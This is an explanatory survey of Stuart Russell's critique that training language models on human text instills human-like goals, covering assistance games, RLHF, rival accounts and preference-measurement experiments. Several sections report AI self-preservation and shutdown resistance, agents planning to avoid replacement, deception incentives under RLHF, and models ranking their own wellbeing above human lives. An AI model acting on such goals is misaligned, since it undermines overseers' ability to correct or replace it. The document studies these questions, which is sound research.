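# The Human-Compatible AI Critique of Large Language Models

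## Who makes the critique and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text by training on a very large amount of writing, most of it by people. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all start out this way, and their developers then train them further to act as assistants. Since 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that this method is fundamentally unsafe. He argues that a system that imitates people may acquire goals like theirs, that nobody understands its workings well enough to check, and that the corrections developers add afterwards leave gaps. For these reasons, Russell and several colleagues backed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training the largest models, and they have since asked governments to make developers prove certain properties of a system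 before releasing it.

### Russell and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Russell helped to define the mainstream of AI that he now attacks. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used by more than 1,500 universities, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. The first edition organised the subject around agents that maximise some measure of performance, such as finding a short route or winning a game. In ERR's *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, Russell said that he had missed the flaw in this approach at the time, which is that nobody can fit everything that matters into one measure. The textbook later included an example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

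Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. CHAI (2022) counted 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and around 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. CHAI's *About* lists sponsors including Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The center's stated aim is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", and much of the later argument depends on the word "provably". Russell (2023) explained in *Progress Report* that someone must be able to prove that a system will work, both in situations its designers expected and in those they did not, and that seeming to work is not enough.

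Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the group worried mainly about machines that pursue a fixed objective their designers got slightly wrong. Russell calls this the King Midas problem. In 2020, Quanta Magazine described his remedy as a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machine would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

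Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) expressed this mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the Berkeley group now calls the result an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that only the person knows. The machine holds a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it observes the person's actions. Suppose a machine is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. It estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Booking at once yields +10 on average. Asking first yields more, because Harriet will refuse the room whenever its value to her is negative. She refuses four times in ten, which yields 0, and accepts six times in ten, which yields +30 on average, so asking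 is worth +18. The same arithmetic gives the machine a reason to let Harriet switch it off, unless it becomes certain of what she would choose.

The example assumes that Harriet knows what she wants and answers accordingly. Russell acknowledged in 2020 that people behave so irrationally that their preferences may be very hard to reconstruct, and that those preferences change. The computation is also difficult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a single-agent planning problem, in which the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. This is far easier than the general case of two agents with private information, but still very hard. Russell is comparing language models, which are in daily use, with an approach that is still mostly theoretical. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to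 safety researchers, Russell (2024) reported an assistance-game solver that could help a player build things in Minecraft, but said the approach was some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

Russell has kept to this idea. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his interview with The Information, reports that in October 2026 he called building machines that know exactly what people want an unattainable goal. In his view, a machine has to keep acting well despite that uncertainty.

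### How developers train a language model

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, explained it by starting with older, simpler models. A bigram model counts pairs of words, so it rates "happy birthday" as more likely than "happy under", and the text it generates hardly resembles English. A model that uses the three preceding words produces fairly grammatical text that wanders from topic to topic. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described uses the preceding 3,000 words and has 175 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), tuned on several hundred billion words. This stage produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer a question rather than follow it with more questions.

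In supervised fine-tuning, the developer hires pairs of people to write conversations, with one person playing the user and the other playing a polite and helpful machine. The model then learns to predict text of that kind, so it is still imitating people, in this case workers playing a role.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a different training signal. Thousands of people rank alternative answers by qualities such as accuracy and politeness. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Russell told the senators that without this stage ChatGPT would be prone to racist remarks and to helping with bioweapons, and that RLHF reduces the frequency of such answers, "although not to zero".

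Anthropic, which makes Claude, added a variant called constitutional AI, in which the language model criticises and ranks its own candidate answers against a list of principles in plain English. This saves human labour, but Russell cautioned that nobody can guarantee that the model's rankings match the ones people would have given.

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check has since become another standard stage. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes code that must pass a set of tests, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Models trained this way write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers extend the method to agents, which operate a browser or a command line over many steps, with a reward that depends on the outcome. Russell told ERR that he would have to add reasoning and post-training (everything after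 pretraining) to the 2020 edition of his textbook. In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he named agents as one of the two big changes of the preceding year.

Russell set out the critique in 2023 with pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and constitutional AI in mind, and some details are now out of date. He told the Senate that language models cannot deliberate at length before producing output because the input passes through a fixed number of layers, but the reasoning he described to ERR gets around that limit. A larger difficulty is identifying where a model's goals come from. In the 2024 talk he distinguished language models, which imitate, from systems that optimise a fixed objective. RLHF already blurred this distinction because it optimises a learned score, and training on checkable tasks blurs it further. A model from 2026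 has been trained to imitate people and has also been rewarded extensively for results. If it resists a shutdown or breaks into a server, the cause might be the human text, the reward, or both, so the King Midas problem of misspecified objectives applies again, alongside the newer problem of goals learned through imitation.

### Four claims

People often meet Russell's argument as a single verdict on language models. It contains four claims, and someone can accept some of them without the others:

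1. Training a model to imitate people gives it goals like theirs.
2. Nobody can find out which goals a given model has.
3. Training after pretraining makes bad behaviour rarer and does not rule it out.
4. Therefore nobody can make a high-confidence statement about the model's safety, meaning a claim about how rarely it will fail, backed by an argument whose assumptions a regulator can check.

The claim about imitation goes back to the 2016 paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that a robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" In an assistance game, the designer prevents this by fixing the robot's objective as the person's benefit. Pretraining has no such step. The model learns to produce what people produce, and if it also picks up their motives, nothing redirects those motives towards the user's benefit. Russell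 told the senators that a language model might properly pursue human-like goals on behalf of humans, "but not on its own behalf". He has since grown more confident that models have goals. In 2023 he said that models "may be forming their own objectives", and in 2024 that "you're going to get goals inside the large language models". More recently, Hindustan Times quoted him as saying that developers are producing "imitation humans".

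The claim about opacity means that engineers do not understand what a model's parameters do together, even though they can read every one. Russell acknowledged in his testimony that hundreds of papers had tried to explain this. There is some tension between this claim and the one about imitation. If nobody can identify a model's goals by examining its internals, nobody can confirm that way that it has any, so Russell has to argue from the training method and outward behaviour.

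Russell told the Senate that later training methods, RLHF and constitutional AI, are "highly porous", and compared them to a nuclear design that leaks all the time and often explodes. This is a claim about how often the methods fail, so counting failures can support it. In New Delhi he made the stronger claim that no repair of this kind could ever be enough. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reported him as saying that training on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe" and that "no amount of papering over that problem" will fix it. That claim needs an argument about what the method can achieve in principle.

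The conclusion about high-confidence statements depends less on imitation than Russell's presentation suggests. If nobody understands a system, and repairs to it leave an unknown number of failures, a regulator has little evidence to judge it by, whether or not it has goals. The imitation claim matters mostly because a machine that pursues its own goals can do more harm than one that errs at random. Imitation might well produce goals, but high-confidence statements might still become possible if researchers learned to identify those goals from the model's parameters. In 2024 Russell complained that AI companies cite the impossibility of such statements as a reason not to be regulated, when the impossibility comes from the technology they chose.

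### How it differs from the "stochastic parrots" view

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, meaning that they stitch together likely sequences of words without any grasp of meaning. Russell shares several of their doubts. He told the Senate that ChatGPT may not be answering questions in the usual sense, and that there was evidence it did not consult a coherent internal model of the world. He also rejects the idea that making language models bigger will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every area. Norvig, his co-author, disagrees and thinks the basic template of AGI already exists, much as the Wright brothers had the basic template of an airplane.

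The critique fails if the parrot view is right and language models only recombine phrases, because such a device would have no goals to hide and would pose no problem of control. Russell said that language models fall somewhere between a printed page, which displays an intelligent person's words, and an intelligent human being, but that nobody knows where. His argument depends on a conversation being able to trigger a goal-seeking mode, his term for a learned pattern in which the model chooses words that further a particular goal. It does not require the model to understand anything in a deeper sense.

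### The quarrel is not with learning from people

In a footnote to his Senate testimony, Russell wrote that assistance games "include RLHF as a special case", which complicates the view of RLHF as a mere patch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown how a related, older technique, which infers a person's reward function from behaviour, fits into an assistance game. They split the game into a learning phase, in which the person demonstrates, and a deployment phase, in which the machine acts alone. The older technique is then the machine's best response to a person who acts as if no machine were watching. RLHF fits the same structure if the raters' rankings count as the person's moves.

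As a special case of an assistance game, RLHF is more limited. The developer learns a reward function and then optimises it, whereas an assistance game treats the reward as an unknown part of the environment, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains in its chapter on alignment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that the separate reward model limits how the system can reason about what it knows of people's preferences, and suggests that assistance games might remove this limit. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which received CHAI funding, argues that they could also remove incentives for deception that RLHF creates. The intuition is that a system trained with RLHF gains by pleasing a rater, even with a false answer, while an assistant that shares the person's reward gains nothing by deceiving them. These proposed benefits are more a hope for future systems than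 a finding about present ones, and Russell concedes in a footnote that the technology is far from ready to serve as a template that regulators could require.

Russell's testimony is not quite consistent about RLHF and constitutional AI. He called them porous methods for improving safety after the fact, but some pages later he listed both, along with assistance games, among the research threads on systems that are safe by design. He probably thinks learning from human preferences is sound in principle but objects to applying it to a model that has already been trained to imitate human writing and that nobody understands.

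### Who speaks for the camp

Nearly all the public statements come from Russell, and they do not necessarily represent the views of everyone who has worked with him. CHAI's 2023 report, which he wrote with the center's staff, is more cautious about language models than his speeches. It argues that they work "according to unknown principles" and fail in unpredictable ways. This covers opacity and the lack of proof, but the report's remarks on language models do not discuss imitated goals.

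Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2016 paper, directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and holds a post at Berkeley, according to the FAR AI profile *Anca Dragan*. In an undated statement, Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan*, she doubted that current progress would lead to general AI any time soon, but said that current methods do not let designers build agents that avoid harmful side effects. Her concern applies to design in general, including that of quite narrow tools.

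CHAI's *Our People* lists former members Rohin Shah, Michael Dennis and Alex Turner at Google DeepMind, Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer at OpenAI, Smitha Milli at Meta, and Lawrence Chan at METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Some of these entries are years old, and where people work doesn't establish what they believe. But the entries place Toyer on OpenAI's model safety team and Shah on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, so at least some people who trained at CHAI went on to work on safety at the companies whose basic method Russell calls intrinsically unsafe.

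## The theoretical argument that imitating people produces human-like goals

Russell's argument about imitation is short. Most of it appears in his July 2023 testimony to the Senate, and he added the premise that holds it together in his July 2024 talk. It has four steps:

1. Each word that a person writes or speaks is a decision to choose that word in that context.
2. People's goals guide those decisions. A journalist wants to keep the reader's attention, a candidate wants votes, and a suitor wants to get married.
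3. Pretraining adjusts a language model until it makes much the same decisions.
4. The simplest mechanism that copies the decisions well contains something like the goals.

The last step uses Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is usually the best one. In the talk, Russell said that when a goal-driven system supplies the data, training is likely to create something in the imitator that "resembles the data-generating mechanism". For example, a model could predict ten thousand sales emails using a long list of separate rules about when discounts, deadlines and compliments appear. It could also use a shorter description, that the writer wants to make a sale, from which most of those rules follow. A network has a limited number of parameters, so training probably favours the shorter description.

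In a 2023 interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell said that a system with the same goals as a writer will be good at producing the same kind of writing. He thought this was the natural explanation for a chatbot that keeps returning to one aim, but conceded that "you could come up with other explanations for it".

In his testimony, Russell compared goals to languages. Pretraining data contains many languages, and a model still learns to continue a French sentence in French. He expects a model to learn goal-seeking modes in the same way, with something in the conversation switching one on. In his statement to a Senate forum that December, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) wrote that one "expects" imitation to give models human-like objectives, but that nobody can determine when these might become active.

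### Why Russell thinks this is worse than a badly chosen objective

Russell told the senators that the situation with language models is worse than the King Midas problem, because "we don't even know what their objectives are". A designer who gives a machine the wrong objective can at least read it and correct the mistake. Designers can't check a language model's goals this way, because the model picks them up from text and nobody wrote them down.

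The goals may also conflict, because millions of people wrote the training text for perhaps thousands of purposes. Russell gives the example of a model that tries to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. He worried that different people would trigger opposite persuasive goals in the model, and that this would polarise them.

A designer can reduce the King Midas problem by specifying the objective better, but imitating people more faithfully does not obviously help, because it also means imitating their motives more faithfully. In 2024 Russell called this creating "machines with deviant goals on purpose". A goal such as getting married is deviant in a machine even though it is normal in a person.

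This depends on his distinction between a machine pursuing a goal for someone else and pursuing it for itself. Finding a cheap flight and becoming rich are both human goals. A travel assistant is useful when it takes on its user's goal of finding a cheap flight, but the user gains nothing if the assistant wants to become rich itself. Imitation may produce the selfish kind of goal, because people who write "I want" usually want something for themselves, and a model that produces such text takes the writer's place.

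Russell is probably right that goals learned by imitation are harder to identify than specified ones, but it is less clear that they would do more harm. A machine that relentlessly maximises a slightly wrong objective could be more destructive than one that shifts between ordinary human goals. People's writing also contains their scruples, so if training copies their ambitions, it should copy some of those scruples too.

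### The argument as a calculation

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, supplied the mathematics necessary for Russell's argument, though he was not writing about Russell. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes how people produce text in three stages. A writer from some population has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I based on them, and then produces a text U based on I. The developer collects only the texts, so a language model learns the overall distribution of U, which mixes texts from all the writers.

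But to predict the rest of a document well, the model has to infer roughly what kind of person wrote the beginning. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that starts by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so the model can't rely on having seen the sentence before and has to predict what else someone with that belief would think.

Russell's argument concerns goals, so we can fold everything about the writer into a single hidden goal, g. The model's prediction is then a weighted average:

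p(next word | conversation) = Σ p(g | conversation) × p(next word | g, conversation)

The sum runs over all the goals a writer might have. The first factor is how probable each goal is given the conversation so far, and the second is how probable the next word is for a writer with that goal. Bayes' rule updates the first factor as the conversation proceeds. If a writer with one goal is 30 times more likely to write a message than writers with other goals are, the odds of that goal rise by a factor of 30.

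Suppose that persuasion, meaning trying to win the other person over whatever they say, has a prior probability of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. A message that is 30 times more likely in a persuasive conversation than in other conversations raises the odds to 30 to 49, a probability of about 38%. A second such message raises them to 900 to 49, or about 95%. After two messages, persuasion, which the model would otherwise hardly ever attempt, governs nearly everything it writes.

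The same calculation explains why changing the subject may not work. Suppose the user now asks about gardening, and this question is equally likely in either kind of conversation. The probability of persuasion then stays at 95%. To lower it, the user has to write something that is more likely in an ordinary conversation. A message 30 times more likely there would return the probability to 38%. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot behaved similarly when it kept returning to its declarations of love.

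The model's own words also become part of the conversation. If the model is well calibrated, they do not raise the probability of persuasion on average, but they tend to move it toward 0% or 100% in each conversation. If the probability starts at 38% and the user adds nothing more, about 38 in every 100 continuations would become clear attempts to persuade, and the rest clearly would not. Each conversation acquires a fairly definite goal even though the model has no overall preference. This is how one model could argue opposite sides of global warming with two different users.

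### Where the steps are weak

Not all text is written in pursuit of a goal. Andreas points out that training data includes text from automated processes, text written with no particular intention, and text that reflects a mood more than a plan. This is a limited problem for Russell's argument, since plenty of goal-driven writing remains.

Training also copies people's decisions imperfectly. In 2022 Andreas quoted a model-written passage whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but then said she had always made it for them as a child. No person with coherent beliefs would write both. But such mistakes become rarer as models improve, so the claim that training copies decisions gets stronger over time.

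The main difficulty with the argument is its use of Occam's razor. Millions of people with incompatible goals produced the text, so the simplest mechanism for predicting it is probably one general procedure that takes a goal from the conversation and works out which words would further it. Such a model would contain many goals and the machinery to pursue them, but it would have no standing goal of its own. The simplest imitator might well have a goal built in if a single writer with a single goal had produced all the text.

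### Having a goal and representing one

Andreas tested a small version of this idea. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labeling the articles by author type.

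The network still learned to tell the three types of author apart. When it generated new articles, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with type B, and 36% only with type O. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state partway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for type A articles, the network produced type A statements 89% of the time. The internal representation of the author therefore affected what the network wrote.

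He found the same pattern in earlier work on real text. Other researchers had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. The unit predicted the reviewers' star ratings (reduced to good or bad) with 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen any ratings. Setting the unit to a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints, respectively. In work on a larger model, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered the share to below 20%.

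This partly supports Russell, because it is evidence that predicting text can teach a model to represent what a writer is trying to do, and that this representation then drives what the model writes. Andreas says that in such contexts a model has goals in the sense that a robot's planning software has them. But he denies that the encyclopedia network as a whole is an agent, because it cannot hold one set of beliefs across articles. He also warns that the results for real models cover narrow aspects of belief and intention, which do not amount to a general system of goals.

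Whether a model has a goal or only represents one may matter less than it seems to. Suppose a program learns to predict grandmasters' chess moves, and someone connects it to a board so that it plays whatever it predicts. It will beat most opponents even if it doesn't have the goal of winning. In strange positions, a program with that goal will search for whatever wins, while the predictor will play what a grandmaster would probably play, including the typical mistakes. But grandmasters are resourceful, so a very good predictor has to be resourceful too, and the better it imitates them, the harder it is to tell the two programs apart by their play.

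Russell's 2023 view, in which a conversation activates one of many modes, therefore passes this test fairly well. His later claim that models pursue these goals on their own account needs evidence that Occam's razor does not provide, such as a goal that stays fixed when the conversation changes.

### The role-play objection

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, accept much of the mechanism but reject the talk of goals. They think of a chatbot as playing a character. The training text contains many characters, from sources such as novels, screenplays and interviews, and the opening of a conversation suggests which one the model should continue. Science fiction contains many AIs that attack people to protect themselves, so a model will play one if given a suitable prompt.

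Shanahan and colleagues think a model is more like an improviser who keeps many possible parts open at once than an actor who studies a single part in advance. They explain this with the game of 20 questions. A person who plays the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model may play without choosing an object, giving only answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different one. They argue that a model similarly keeps a distribution over characters that fit the conversation, rather than settling on one, and that each new line narrows the distribution. This is close to the calculation above, with characters in place of goals.

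"Role play with large language models" concludes that the characters a chatbot plays can appear to have goals, but the underlying model has none, "not even simulated versions". The paper argues that the model has no true voice, so a user who gets a chatbot to issue threats has not uncovered its true nature.

Shanahan and colleagues provide much of the reply themselves, writing that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat. If the chatbot can send email or move money, a person it defrauds is harmed even if it was only playing a part. For safety purposes, Russell could therefore give up the word "goal" and keep most of his conclusion.

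The objection also applies less well to newer models, because it depends on the model not committing itself. A footnote in the paper mentions that a model could easily do so by recording its chosen object in a hidden monologue. Reasoning models can now do this, and agents can keep notes over many steps. An agent that has written down a plan to avoid replacement will read it again at each later step, which keeps the odds on the corresponding goal high in the calculation above. A goal that started as one possible role among many would then have become a fixed part of the agent's circumstances.

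Shanahan and colleagues also limit their account to base models and say it is unclear how further training with reinforcement learning affects it. Such training may start to break down the distinction between the model and the characters it plays. A developer who rewards a model millions of times for playing one character might eventually produce a model that can hardly play any other. Shanahan and colleagues still prefer to describe a fine-tuned model's apparent desire to survive as role-play, but by then this is more a choice of vocabulary than a prediction about what the model will do.

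### The actress objection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to end in disaster, rejects Russell's argument for nearly the opposite reason. It thinks models will acquire goals, but not human ones. MIRI makes this case in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to its book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

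The supplement gives the example of an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar, each as an individual. She does not get drunk by doing this. If she did, her predictions would get worse, and she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. So if someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as training adjusts a network, the adjustments would steer her away from drunkenness.

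It also explains why people get this wrong. A person can predict how an angry friend will behave by feeling a little of the anger, because their brains are similar. A language model begins with nothing in common with the people it predicts, so it can't predict them this way. The supplement adds that good reasoning about a complicated event rarely works by re-enacting it. A predictor usually has to keep track of several things that might happen.

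Russell partly agrees. He told the World Economic Forum that language models, as intellects, are "not human-shaped at all", since they have read vastly more than any person could. He claims only that an intellect of a very different shape could still pick up human goals.

The best answer to the actress analogy is that drunkenness is an unusually favourable example for it. Being drunk makes prediction worse, but wanting to win an argument does not. To predict what a skilled persuader will say next, a model has to work out what would be persuasive, which is a large part of what the persuader does. MIRI could respond that the actress uses this skill on demand and stops afterwards. That seems right for a base model, and it agrees with the conclusion that the model supplies the ability to pursue a goal set by the conversation.

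Another problem with the comparison is that an actress had a life and wishes of her own before she took the part. A base model has done nothing except predict text, so it is hard to see where hidden goals of its own would have come from. MIRI has a better case for later models, which developers also train to solve problems and please raters, but any strange goals that result would come more from rewards than from prediction.

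The two sides differ over what curated text could achieve. If imitation passes on goals, a developer might improve a model by training it only on the words of kind people. MIRI predicts that such a model would express beautiful sentiments but that "it wouldn't be real". Russell's argument seems to imply that the training would help at least a little. Yet he told the Senate that he saw no obvious way to fix the problems of imitation short of abandoning language models as a route to general-purpose AI. This may be because he distinguishes goals by whom they benefit. Kind people still want to stay alive, earn a living and find a partner, and Russell does not want a machine to pursue any of these for itself.

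### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop deep learning, is Russell's most prominent ally on this point. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect a model trained on human text to absorb "the full range of human goals", including malicious ones. The mechanism they describe is nearly the same as the mixture described above. A prompt evokes a particular kind of person, and the model infers what that person would want and generates words that carry out that goal. Nobody can anticipate every context, or therefore every persona the model might adopt.

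They also address the hope that a system that imitates people will be no more dangerous than a person. The model learns from almost everyone who has written anything, so it can plan with knowledge that no individual has. It can use fast search programs and other tools, and millions of copies can exchange information far more quickly than people can talk. They think an ordinary human survival instinct would be seriously dangerous in a system with these advantages. This partly answers the worry that Russell overstates the harm of human-like goals, but it doesn't explain why the system would copy people's ambitions more reliably than their scruples.

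Bengio and colleagues give imitation a smaller role than Russell does. They treat it as one of two main routes to dangerous goals, along with training on rewards. They say the main reason to expect self-preservation is that staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. A machine could work this out without having read about people's fear of death.

They also reject a premise that Russell's argument appears to need. They write that a system can model agents scientifically, including people, without being an agent itself. It could learn a great deal about ambition without becoming ambitious. This position is in some tension with their own account of imitation. They define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in the world to another, and say that a classifier trained to give accurate probabilities does not qualify. But pretraining also rewards accurate probabilities,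 in this case for the next word. The most natural way to reconcile these claims is that a language model becomes agent-like when someone samples words from it and lets those words affect the world.

Their proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would explain human behaviour without imitating it. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that might account for the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. If the training data contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", a language model learns to produce that sentence in suitable contexts. Scientist AI would record only that someone wrote it and look for the causes, which might include the writer's beliefs and motives. It would separately estimate how likely the statement is to be true. The system would therefore represent human goals as explanations of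 what people wrote, without using them to choose its own output.

Several features of the design are meant to prevent goals from re-emerging. The system answers each question without memory of earlier ones. Its training objective does not depend on what happens in the world after it answers. Each well-posed question has exactly one correct probability, so in principle the system cannot choose an answer for the effects it would have.

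Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this might fail. A published prediction can influence what happens, and if several different predictions would each come true once published, the system would in effect be choosing between futures. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting the results. Their short-term plan still starts from an imitator, because it fine-tunes an existing frontier model into a safety filter for other AI systems. Only the long-term version, trained from scratch, is supposed to avoid "human-imitating tendencies", and it relies on methods that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried at the scale of current models.

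Russell would still build agents, but have them play assistance games. In his 2024 talk, he also proposed "formal oracles", non-agent systems that only choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument, as a fallback if the alternative is to shut AI down. He and Bengio both want to replace imitation, and differ mainly on whether a safe replacement can be an agent.

### What the argument predicts

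Attempts by AI systems to avoid shutdown fit Russell's argument, but they can't alone show that imitation is responsible, because another explanation predicts them just as well. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes such behaviour to instrumental convergence, the principle that any system with a goal benefits from remaining able to pursue it. In Chin's account, the behaviour comes from pursuing a goal with tools and some awareness of the situation, not from survival instincts. Russell accepts a similar mechanism for machines with fixed objectives, which he testified may take steps to pre-empt human interference.

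The accounts do disagree about other things. Their proponents stated only some of the predictions below, and the rest follow from the reasoning.

| Account | Which goals to expect | Effect of removing text about a goal from pretraining | Without any training on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (Russell) | Human goals, including ones of no use for the task | The goal weakens | Goals still appear |
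| Role-play (Shanahan and colleagues) | Those of whichever character fits the conversation, including fictional AIs | Characters with that goal become rarer | Characters still appear |
| Instrumental convergence (Chin) | Survival, resources and whatever else helps with most tasks | Little change | Goals appear once someone gives the system a task to pursue |
| Actress (MIRI) | Strange goals unlike people's | The performance changes and the goals behind it do not | Prediction alone does not make the model human-like |

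The best evidence that imitation produces human-like goals would come from goals that serve no purpose for the machine. Wanting to marry a user does not help a search engine search, so instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect that goal. Imitation does give a reason, because people want to marry each other and often write about it. The same applies to wanting praise or holding a grudge.

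The accounts also differ on what a system would protect if it tried to protect itself. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the "self" could be a set of goals, in which case a system might accept replacement by a successor that shared them. Shanahan and colleagues expect this to depend on the character, so one might try to save its servers and another only the current conversation. If a system had copied people's fear of death, it would presumably resist replacement even by a successor with identical goals.

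Russell's view is much harder to separate from the role-play view. Both predict that human goals will appear in base models and that the conversation will determine which ones. If Russell means only that a model contains goal-seeking modes, the two views predict almost the same behaviour. They make clearly different predictions only if he means that a model pursues goals on its own account. Its aims should then persist across unrelated conversations and interfere with whatever character it is playing. An experimenter could test this by starting many conversations with different roles and checking whether the same aim repeatedly interferes with the role.

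Rewards could also explain the goals of a fully trained model, so a cleaner test would use a base model and vary its training text. The evidence would most favour Russell over Chin and MIRI if a base model pursued a human goal that didn't help with its task, and pursued it less after developers filtered that goal out of the data.

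## Controlled experiments that look for goals in language models

Training several base models on different text to compare their goals takes a lot of computing power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI systems in *Alignment Pretraining*. Their models were small by current standards, but each took about 20,000 chip-hours to train. Many experiments instead start with a finished assistant and either ask what it prefers or put it in a situation that threatens its goal. These experiments can show that an assistant behaves as though it had goals, but they are weaker evidence about which stage of training the goals came from.

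### Measuring preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and checked whether a single ranking could account for the answers.

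To do this, they gave each outcome x a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose every variance is 0.5, and a model picks a kayak over a horse 84% of the time and a horse over $10 84% of the time. Each of these pairs is one unit apart, so the kayak and the $10 are two units apart, and the model should pick the kayak about 98% of the time. A model with no underlying ranking would often break such predictions.

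Larger models had more consistent preferences. The chance of finding a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest ones. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic measurement on seven newer models, with outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting.

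Some of the preferences look human. OpenAI's GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, as people tend to. Someone who discounts this way wants a much larger premium to wait a month starting today than to wait from the twelfth month to the thirteenth. A language model has no use for money, so imitation explains this habit better than any benefit to the model. Other results look less human. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to future changes to their values, although Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not mean present models resist such changes.

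Consistent answers do not require a goal, however. A novelist could fill in the same questionnaire on behalf of a character, and a better novelist would do it more consistently. Larger models might therefore be more consistent only because they are better at staying in character. The method also hides some inconsistency, because the researchers average over both orders of the options. A model that always picks the first option would therefore appear indifferent between the two.

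A goal should also affect what a model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. One test is to ask for a general preference and then pose the same choice in a concrete setting, as *Alignment Revisited* (2025) does with attitudes to risk and fairness. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses its fitted rankings in experiments on behaviour and reports a gap between the rankings and the behaviour. This is a serious problem for reading the rankings as goals, because a model can apparently rank outcomes very consistently without working towards the ones it ranks highest.

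Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that language models are also inconsistent in judging how strong preferences are. If a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $20 to swap the second for the first. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce such judgments. They asked about a person's preferences, not the model's own, so their finding does not directly refute Mazeika and colleagues. But it casts doubt on the exchange rates between lives, because those depend on how strongly a model prefers each outcome as well as how it ranks them.

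Researchers also disagree about whether the rankings are a property of the model or depend on the situation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that they stay stable when questions are translated into seven languages, rephrased or padded with irrelevant text, but argues that they change with the context in which a model is deployed. The role-play view predicts roughly this pattern, because a model may play a different character when it is given a new job but not when a question is reworded.

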